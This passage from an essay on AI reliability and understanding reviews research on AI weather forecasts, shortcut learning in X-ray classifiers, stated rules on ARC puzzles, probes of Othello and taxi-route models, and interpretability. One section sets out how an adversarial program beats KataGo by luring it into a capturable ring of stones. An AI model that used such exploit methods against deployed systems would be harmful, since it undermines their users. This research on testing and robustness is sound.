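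Broad training data also makes it hard to test whether a model can handle anything new, because few people can list what the data contained. Weather forecasting allows a better test, since researchers know exactly which decades of weather a model learned from.

### Weather beyond the record

Physics-based weather models use equations to calculate how the atmosphere will move, and the same equations apply to record storms and ordinary weather. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, and in the 2020s they began to match or beat physics-based models on average accuracy. If a system needs to know mechanisms to handle new conditions, physics-based models should still be better at predicting events more extreme than any in the AI models' training data.

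In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had no tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. They then tested the versions on category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without the stronger storms could not forecast these accurately, even though it scored about as well as the others on global weather, so that score did not reveal the failure.

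Other versions of FourCastNet were trained on data that left out strong cyclones from one ocean region, such as the North Atlantic, but kept those from elsewhere. These versions had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in the excluded region. FourCastNet could therefore generalise from strong storms in some regions to strong storms in another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about actual record-breaking weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They compared several AI models with the leading physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models made larger errors at nearly all forecast ranges and predicted too few records.

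Later research disputes what this comparison measured. Suppose that after certain conditions the temperature reaches 45°C one day in ten and 35°C on the other days. A model that forecasts the average, 36°C, is nine degrees too low on every hot day. A model that always forecasts 45°C is right on the hot days and ten degrees too high on the others. Anyone who checks only the hot days will prefer the second model.

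*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that a similar effect explains the result. ECMWF's model predicts records much more often than the AI models, whose forecasts tend toward an average or middle value. It therefore looks better when researchers select cases in which a record occurred, and usually worse when they penalise false alarms heavily. All the models' forecasts contained about the same amount of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected each model's forecasts statistically before comparing them. Two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record levels.

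The objection is weaker against the FourCastNet experiment, because Sun and colleagues compared versions of the same model, all with the same training goal. It also doesn't help someone who needs a warning but gets only the raw forecast of 36°C.

Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing a set of possible forecasts, so that a 10% chance of 45°C appears as a 10% chance. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared such models with ECMWF's own set of forecasts on extreme heat over land. The AI models did better in every region and at every forecast range tested, and missed fewer records. *Beyond the record* (2026) likewise reports that such models beat leading physics-based systems on most of the variables and forecast ranges it covers, even when conditions exceed local records.

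A temperature that breaks the local record in one city may be ordinary in another, and the model has learned from both. FourCastNet similarly applied what it had learned from one ocean to another. These results are good evidence that AI models can forecast events that are new to a place, but weaker evidence that they can forecast events stronger than any in their training data.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. For the 2025 season, Google DeepMind's FGN forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's set of forecasts did in about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and medium range, and the spread of its forecasts did not match the real uncertainty. One likely reason for the weak winds is that FGN first learned from a reconstruction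 of past weather that also makes cyclones too weak. Further training on better data had not removed the error.

After Chalumeau and colleagues removed the differences in overall strength, FGN and a second AI model, GenCast, also reproduced the way wind and pressure vary together in cyclones. FGN did so even though its training scored each variable and location separately and never directly rewarded getting that relation right. The models may therefore have learned some of the physics from data. If so, their success would show that developers don't have to write the equations in, but not that a forecaster can do without knowledge of mechanisms. None of the 2026 comparisons removed the strong storms from the training data, so they don't settle whether the newer models could do what FourCastNet could not.

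## What errors behind high scores reveal

One version of FourCastNet failed on the strongest storms, but its overall score didn't show this. Psychologists distinguish performance, the score on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. A pupil who has memorised the answer sheet performs well without being competent, and a competent pupil who can't read the examiner's handwriting performs badly. Examining the errors as well as the score sometimes makes it possible to tell these cases apart, which can't be done from the score alone.

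### Which hospital took the X-ray

Classifier B, which diagnoses pneumonia from a mark in the corner of the image, closely resembles models studied in real research. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested the networks on new patients from both places and on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

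They measured success by a figure called the AUC. This is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. These are the results for the network that learned from both hospitals:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
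| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than the score at either hospital because more than nine in ten of the patients with pneumonia were at Mount Sinai, while eight in ten of the others were at NIH. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without, the first is at Mount Sinai and the second at NIH about 73% of the time, and the rule ranks that pair correctly. About 25% of the time both are at the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time. That gives an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind.

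A network can follow such a rule because the images contain clues to which hospital they came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the corner would have done little to hide the hospital, since most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source with at least 95% certainty.

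To test whether the networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

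The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from familiar hospitals and the worse they did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the gap in the last row is too large to be due to chance.

The original network had learned something about lungs, since it scored at least as well in Indiana as the networks trained at a single hospital, which got 0.725 and 0.756. Using the hospital as a clue was also reasonable, because patients at Mount Sinai were much more likely to have pneumonia, and a good doctor would take that into account. But the score of 0.931 reflects both skill at reading lungs and information about where the patients were, and only the skill helps in Indiana.

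DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems for detecting COVID-19 also relied on such clues and failed in new hospitals. They warned that testing at another hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts, because the same shortcut may work there. Careful data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

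### Correct answers from unintended rules

In late 2024 a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a set of Chollet's ARC puzzles. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues asked whether models that score this well use the ideas the puzzles were built around.

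They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 tasks, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". A task shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models saw each task either as an image or as text, with a digit for each colour. Newer models have since replaced all three of the main ones tested. At medium reasoning effort and without programming tools, they did as follows:

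| Solver | Correct from text | Correct from images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| Humans | not tested | 73.0% |

The solvers also had to state the rule they had found. Beger and colleagues graded these rules by hand, for o3 in every setting and for the other two models when they had tools. The graders called a rule "intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the demonstrations.

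In one task the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. The numbers are arbitrary labels, and although this rule fits every demonstration, it produced the wrong grid on the test. In another task the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude took the numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

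Of o3's correct answers from text, 68% came with an intended rule, 22% with an unintended one and 9% with an incorrect one. For humans the shares were 74%, 3% and 4%, and the other 19% of answers had no gradable rule. Excluding those, 91% of the human rules were intended. The grading involves judgement, and pairs of graders working independently agreed on about 85% of a sample, but the difference between o3 and the humans is probably too large for the grading to explain.

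The published percentages also allow a rough check of whether the intended rules carry over better, since every test grid is a new case. For o3 on text, they work out as follows:

| Rule that o3 stated | Tasks | Share with a correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 262 | 97% |
| Unintended | 136 | 61% |
| Incorrect | 81 | 42% |

Intended and unintended rules both fitted the demonstrations, but the intended ones were much more likely to lead to the right answer on a new grid. The other models show the same pattern. With tools, Gemini's intended rules led to the right answer 95% of the time and its unintended rules 54% of the time. For Claude, the figures were 77% and 36%. This is some of the most direct evidence that grasping the right concept makes success more likely to carry over. It isn't conclusive, because harder puzzles probably lead to both more unintended rules and more mistakes,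 so the rule may not account for the whole gap.

### Low scores that hide an ability

With images, by contrast, the models could sometimes find the rule behind a puzzle and still fail to draw the answer. Without tools, o3 produced the correct grid in 5.6% of tasks but, by the same kind of calculation, stated the intended rule in about 30%. With tools, it solved 29.2% and stated the intended rule in 40.0%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused two colours.

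Other demands of the test lowered scores too. Claude's score on text rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if correct answers in the wrong format count. Even with text and tools, o3 did much worse than people at cleaning up noisy patterns (47% against 89%), which requires reproducing most of a large grid. It did better than people at counting (80% against 61%), where the answers are often small.

The score of 5.6% understates o3's grasp of these concepts. But it is a fair measure of how reliably o3 produces correct grids from images, so anyone who needed such grids would be right to reject the model.

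### A ring of stones

In the board game Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program in the early 2020s, learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but their program could only place stones or pass, like any player.

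This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits", or steps of search, per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's own. It then captured the whole ring, which decided the game. A competent human would have seen the danger and saved the stones. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked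 KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat any opponent.

These are strange errors in Rathkopf and Heinrichs's sense, and KataGo's record had shown no sign of them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

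In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. For all the win rates below, the defended programs used 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer adds positions with rings to its training | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender train in turn | 42% |
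| A program built on a different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

Adding ring positions to KataGo's training made it almost immune to the original adversary. The new adversaries mostly changed the size of the ring, its place on the board or the stones inside it. People find these differences slight and can defend against one version as easily as another. Tseng and colleagues used the transformer to test whether KataGo's usual type of network misjudges large groups because it relies on the stones' immediate surroundings to judge whether they are safe. The transformer failed too, so they now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent that plays exactly like KataGo has little reason to set up ring positions.

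Another adversary found a different blunder, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attack worked in 91% of games at 512 visits but less often when KataGo searched more.

The defences did make attacks harder to mount. One adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how well later versions would do.

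### Human mistakes and stated rules

People have blind spots too, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we measure them. Nobody concludes that we don't understand length, because we trust the ruler over our eyes. This suggests that people can show understanding by how they handle a misleading impression, even if they can't avoid having it. Search does something similar for KataGo by checking the network's initial evaluation against possible continuations, but even ten million visits prevented a loss in only about a quarter of games.

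Some of the comparisons are also unfair to the machines. Nobody gave people the ConceptARC tasks as digits, and they might have looked for number patterns too. Researchers also can't search for a Go master's weaknesses by playing her millions of times while her play stays fixed. Beger and colleagues accept the point about digits, but reply that they were challenging the assumption that a high score shows humanlike abstraction. In Go, the unfairness explains little of the result, because the strategy that beats KataGo fails against amateurs, and a human can use it after studying some games.

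A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's grid in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. This is stronger evidence that the model used its stated rule when the grid was wrong than when it was correct, because an intended rule and an unintended rule can produce the same correct grid. The rules also varied between attempts. When each model tried 48 test cases three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases, so the results describe general tendencies rather than a fixed method for each puzzle.

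A further experiment avoids the objection because it does not rely on the rules the models state. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". This leaves the puzzles unchanged, so a solver that had found the rule and could read the grid would do just as well. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from an average of 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles (now called ARC-AGI-1) and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was too closely fitted to the usual digits, though they call the experiment preliminary. The symbols may also have been harder for the model to read.

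### Unintended rules that work

An unintended rule can still be correct. In one ConceptARC task, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack, but Claude picked the colour that filled its area least densely. This rule works on all of that task's test grids. Examples alone can never single out one rule. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *A2RBench* with the pairs [1, 2] → [2, 4] and [3, 4] → [6, 8], which fit both doubling and a complicated polynomial. They prefer the simplest rule that fits, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the rule will hold for new examples.

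A user needs to know whether the rule will hold in the cases she cares about. Claude's density rule would fail on a slightly different stack. Rules of this sort seem to fail fairly often, since 39% of o3's unintended rules came with a wrong grid.

A shortcut may even work on data from every hospital and still be useless to doctors. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could be accurate on the records of every hospital that uses this treatment, but it would not help an emergency doctor whose patients don't have the tube yet. Testing the network on untreated patients would expose this fault, whereas adding more hospitals to the test would not.

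### Errors that training has removed

The strongest reply is that developers keep removing the errors. Low ARC scores have more than once proved temporary. The best program in the 2024 ARC competition solved about 54% of its puzzles, and soon afterwards o3 scored 88% on a different set. On ARC-AGI-2, Google reported 31% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

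ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, while leading models scored below 1% at release. As with the earlier tests, that low score doesn't establish a limit on what models can do.

The gains on ARC-AGI-2 count heavily against the view that models trained on data can't cope with unfamiliar puzzles. They are weaker evidence of how the models solve them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps some puzzles private, so the answers are hard to memorise. But developers can still train a model on large numbers of similar puzzles, which Chollet thought could produce skill without much ability to generalise. The gains also don't extend to every puzzle of this kind. Ma and colleagues generated new puzzles automatically and found that the best of 14 models solved 39.8%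 of a representative subset, against 68.5% for humans, though newer models may well do better.

Nobody has yet graded the newest models' rules the way Beger and colleagues graded o3's. Without that grading, a high score is good evidence that a model can solve such puzzles, but it doesn't show whether the model uses ideas that would work on other problems.

### Missing cases and missing concepts

An error can mean only that the training or the test left something out, or that the system lacks a concept that would have covered the missing case. One way to tell which is to correct the error and see how many related cases the correction also fixes.

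In the pneumonia study, the gap in scores between the training hospitals and Indiana nearly disappeared once pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals. The original failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a network can learn what pneumonia looks like. It shows that the networks could also raise their scores by using something other than signs of the disease, and that testing at the same hospitals couldn't detect this. The problem was mostly poor coverage in the training data, and better data fixed it. But the corrected score was only about 0.74, so the networks in that experiment were much worse at detecting pneumonia than the higher scores suggested.

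Training KataGo on some rings of stones protected it against those rings, but a slightly different ring then beat it. A human who has seen why one ring is in danger can apply the same reasoning to a ring of any size, because a capture depends on the empty points next to the stones and not on the shape they make. The fact that KataGo's protection didn't extend to the new ring is good evidence that it lacked this understanding. The drop in GPT-5.2's scores when symbols replaced digits is weaker evidence of a similar gap.

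Neither result shows that the system understands nothing. KataGo evaluates most positions better than any human, and on Beckmann and Queloz's view a system can understand one part of a subject well and another not at all. The results also don't show that training could never supply the missing concept. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and that the main obstacle is the resources needed to find them.

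KataGo's losses in games with rings of stones leave its ordinary record intact. A player can still rely on it to review her games, since her opponents rarely build such rings, but a company that offered strangers prizes for beating it would soon lose its money. The company couldn't rely on the long record of wins because it came against a different population of opponents. This would be true even if KataGo understood rings perfectly but had some other weakness that nobody had found.

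## Whether looking inside a model adds to its record

Researchers who could interpret how KataGo's network judges a group of stones might have found its weakness with ring-shaped groups before an opponent exploited it. That would work only if they can interpret the network correctly and their findings predict failures that test scores miss.

### Reading the board and changing it

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from those numbers. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used probes on Othello-GPT, the network that learned Othello from lists of moves, to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong.

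A good score like this can mislead, because the probe may itself be computing the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and it got at least 25% of squares wrong. Most of the information must have come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

A bad score can mislead too. Linear probes, which can only add up the activations with fixed weightings, got at least 20% of squares wrong when trained to predict the colour of each disc, so the board seemed to be stored in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which changes every turn. A linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" was right on 99.6% of squares, compared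 with about 75% for a linear probe for colours.

Even an accurate probe shows only that a network's activations contain the information, not that the network uses it. If a probe could tell from classifier B's activations how cloudy a patient's lungs are, B would still diagnose from the mark in the corner. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch the output, which is called an intervention. Nanda and colleagues shifted Othello-GPT's activations so that they represented one disc as the other player's, then compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.72 without the shift.

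Late in the game, when Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board, it often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where that representation was complete. Even then, altering the representation changed its predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them, like Othello-GPT, learned the layout of the board.

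### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can score well on making legal moves while containing no information about the board. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players drop discs until the board is full, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

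They looked for the same problem in transformers that learned to give directions. Each training example listed an origin and a destination in Manhattan, followed by the turns of a route between them, such as "north, north-east, east". The models never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks. The first model found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips.

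To test whether a model tracks the taxi's position, Vafa and colleagues took pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model that tracks the position should accept the same ones after each. The researchers scored this consistency from 0 to 1. They also added detours by giving each turn a fixed chance of being swapped for a random legal one. The last three columns give the share of routes that were valid from start to finish.

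| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Consistency | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect. The usual test score doesn't distinguish the models, while the consistency score identifies the one that copes best with detours. But the probe, the only measure here that reads activations, gave fairly reassuring results for the two models that collapsed.

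Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct directions with random errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the false streets. They found a similar gap in large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle they set, but scored only 0.21 for consistency.

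All of these tests except the probe examine behaviour. The researchers reconstructed a map from a model's choices, as the observer does in the theorems on world models, so the odd streets could come from a bad internal map or from a good one that the model uses badly.

### A good map, badly used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found a good map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. For 89% of the legal turns they tested, they could also identify which intersection came next.

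The researchers confirmed by intervention that the model uses the map. In 200 test scenes, they changed the taxi's recorded position to a different intersection one turn from its destination. The model then chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of scenes, compared with 8% when they substituted random intersections and none when they changed nothing. They also found a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

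The failures come largely from the way the model stores the map. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger than it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. The signal weakens most when the taxi has already made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination. This is true of 0.1% of the situations in the training data but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map.

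As a check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn. The share of test rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, but the success rate under a severe form of detour rose only from 63% to 72%. A weak signal therefore explains most of the illegal turns but perhaps only a quarter of the detour failures.

The paper then compared five models, including two smaller ones that also learned from random walks. One of the smaller models was additionally trained to predict its own next internal state.

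| Model | Intersections identified reliably from activations | Rides with no illegal turn | Success with severe detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, extra task | 99.9% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

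The two models that collapsed under detours do have poor maps, so the original diagnosis holds for them. The earlier probe scored 91% because it counted correct positions along test routes. The new figure, 12.7%, counts intersections, and includes one only if the reading is right at least 90% of the time. Both are evidence from inside the same kind of network, so the result depends heavily on which measure a tester picks.

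The new measure separates models that the usual test score doesn't distinguish. It is less informative about the three good models, whose figures lie within 0.3 points of each other while their success with detours ranges from 63% to 79%. The consistency test also separates the good models from the bad, and running it doesn't require looking inside the network. For this purpose, inspection added little to a well-designed test of behaviour. It was mainly useful for explaining the failures and correcting the mistaken idea that the random-walk model had no proper map.

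### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied a different test of behaviour to a transformer that predicts the paths of planets. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

Kepler's ellipses also predicted orbits very accurately, but they didn't include Newton's idea of a force. In his law, the force between a sun and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the model had learned anything similar, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of correct forces and had it predict the rest. A model that already used masses and distances should have needed few examples.

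The model predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different law each time. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simpler learner, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

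They call their general method an "inductive bias probe". It involves training a model further on many small, invented datasets and examining how the model extends them to new cases, without reading its activations. Several types of network did badly on the probe for Othello. When asked to produce the board, they often produced a wrong one that allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The networks seemed to group positions by what could happen next, much as the taxi model groups intersections.

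Vafa and colleagues prefer to study behaviour rather than activations for two reasons. Probes may find several different descriptions of the world in the same network without showing which one it uses, and what they find may not reflect how the network behaves on new data. Intervention partly answers the first objection. But further training changes the network, so a bad result could also mean that the network contained useful information that the new training did not use.

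In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the orbit model and found a more mundane cause. The developers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol, so the model initially represented neighbouring positions as unrelated. Training only partly fixed this. When Liu and colleagues read the positions back from the model's representations of these symbols, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. The model can hardly calculate distances from such imprecise positions, let alone forces.

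Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, adding some noise to the training data to stop small errors from building up. The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given a long stretch of the past orbit, but formed representations of force when it was given only the last few positions. This shows that transformers can learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits. It is weaker evidence that they will do so unaided, because the researchers shortened the input knowing that in Newton's theory the next position depends only on the very recent past.

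None of this is a defect for someone who only wants to know where a planet will be next month. The model predicts that very well, and Kepler's method would serve just as well. It becomes a defect when developers adapt the model to a new task, assuming that good predictions of orbits show a grasp of gravity.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give practically the same output for every input. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture, in this case a skull. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues trained the second to copy the first one's picture, with the usual method of gradual error correction.

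Because each input is a position in the picture, they could display each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and later layers build on it. The trained network is a patchwork with no sign of symmetry until the final layer. Varying a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it distorts the picture meaninglessly. They selected the examples they printed, but published the full set.

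Kumar and colleagues call the trained network an "imposter" and suspect that large models have the same disorder, which would make them worse at generalising where training data are sparse. One image of a skull gives this hypothesis little support. A reliabilist can also easily reply that, as long as the weights stay fixed, the two networks are right and wrong about the same pixels, so they are equally reliable however untidy one of them is. The disorder would matter when developers retrained the network, because retraining changes the weights, and no test of the current version's behaviour on these pixels would have warned them.

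### How much of a model researchers can explain

Researchers have explained a few small networks almost completely. The circle method accounts for nearly all of what the modular addition network does, and four patterns of interference account for 93.5% of the taxi model's illegal turns in the main test. Both networks learned a single task in a small, closed world.

Large language models are much harder to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method replaces parts of the network with a stand-in that is easier to read, so the explanation is only as faithful as the stand-in. In a companion paper on a smaller research model, the largest stand-in chose the same next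 word as the original about half the time. The researchers correct for the difference with terms that nobody can interpret. Later methods may do better. Each trace explains only one answer to one prompt, so success on a quarter of the prompts doesn't mean that a quarter of the model's behaviour has been explained.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey the field and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think it could, but say it isn't clear that current methods are adequate for the serious failures that tests of behaviour miss. They also warn that partial or incorrect explanations can create false confidence. A developer who relied on the 91% from the first taxi probe, for example, would have expected that model to cope with a closed street.

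The evidence that would matter most for reliability is a forecast, in which researchers inspect several models with equal test scores, predict which will fail after a shift, and then check. Beckmann and colleagues worked with failures that were already known, so they made no such forecast. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), by Victoria Li, Naomi Saphra and colleagues, comes closest. They trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial task that more than one rule could solve, and the models followed different rules on out-of-distribution inputs. The researchers used only ordinary inputs to measure patterns in each model's attention, the mechanism that controls which parts of the input feed into each step. These patterns helped to predict which rule the model would follow. This shows that internal evidence can sometimes predict differences in behaviour that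 ordinary test scores don't reveal. Li, Saphra and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, and their artificial task is very different from a practical shift such as a hospital getting a new scanner.

### One more indicator

A computational reliabilist can accept all these findings. On her view, a probe is an instrument like any other, and people should rely on it to the extent that its readings have been right. Inspection then becomes another item on Durán's list of reliability indicators, and the argument for relying on a tested record still holds.

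The record she asks for would take time to build. Suppose a hospital inspects classifiers before using them on new scanners, and wants to be confident that fewer than one in ten of those it clears will fail there. By the rule of three, about 30 classifiers would have to pass inspection and then all work on their new scanners. The taxi comparison covered five models. The 30 would also have to resemble the classifiers the hospital plans to inspect next, so distribution shift limits the inspection method's record as it does any other.

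The attention study supports her more than it might seem to. The patterns predicted a model's rule even when removing them showed that the rule didn't depend on them, much as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. The only reason to rely on the patterns is how often they predict the rule correctly.

Her reply is less convincing when the explanation is complete. Anyone who read the one-line program that could replace B would know when it will fail, without a record of how earlier predictions of this kind turned out. Similarly, the formulas behind the circle method hold for any two angles, so someone who had checked that the addition network follows them could expect it to get an untested sum right. The reliabilist may reply that reading code and doing trigonometry have good records too, but nobody has to build those records again for each new scanner. This kind of evidence therefore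 covers cases that testing hasn't reached, which is what critics of track records wanted. But it requires an explanation that leaves out nothing important, and nobody has one for a large model.

A partial explanation can still help testers choose which cases to test, and they don't have to trust it, because they can run the test and count the errors. For example, testers who know about the taxi model's weak signal can test it on long rides with the destination still far away. Ordinary testing would rarely include those cases, since a random sample of 1,000 positions from the training routes would contain about one.

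## Why understanding would not by itself make a system trustworthy

If researchers looked inside a system and found that it understood how its environment works, they would know what it could do in new conditions but not what it would do. The radiologist whose hospital pays her for every admission understands X-rays but may still give a false diagnosis. The theorems on world models also leave open how an agent will use its model. An agent with a perfect causal model of the town with flu and pneumonia could use it equally well to reduce pneumonia or to spread it.

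### A coin at the end of the level

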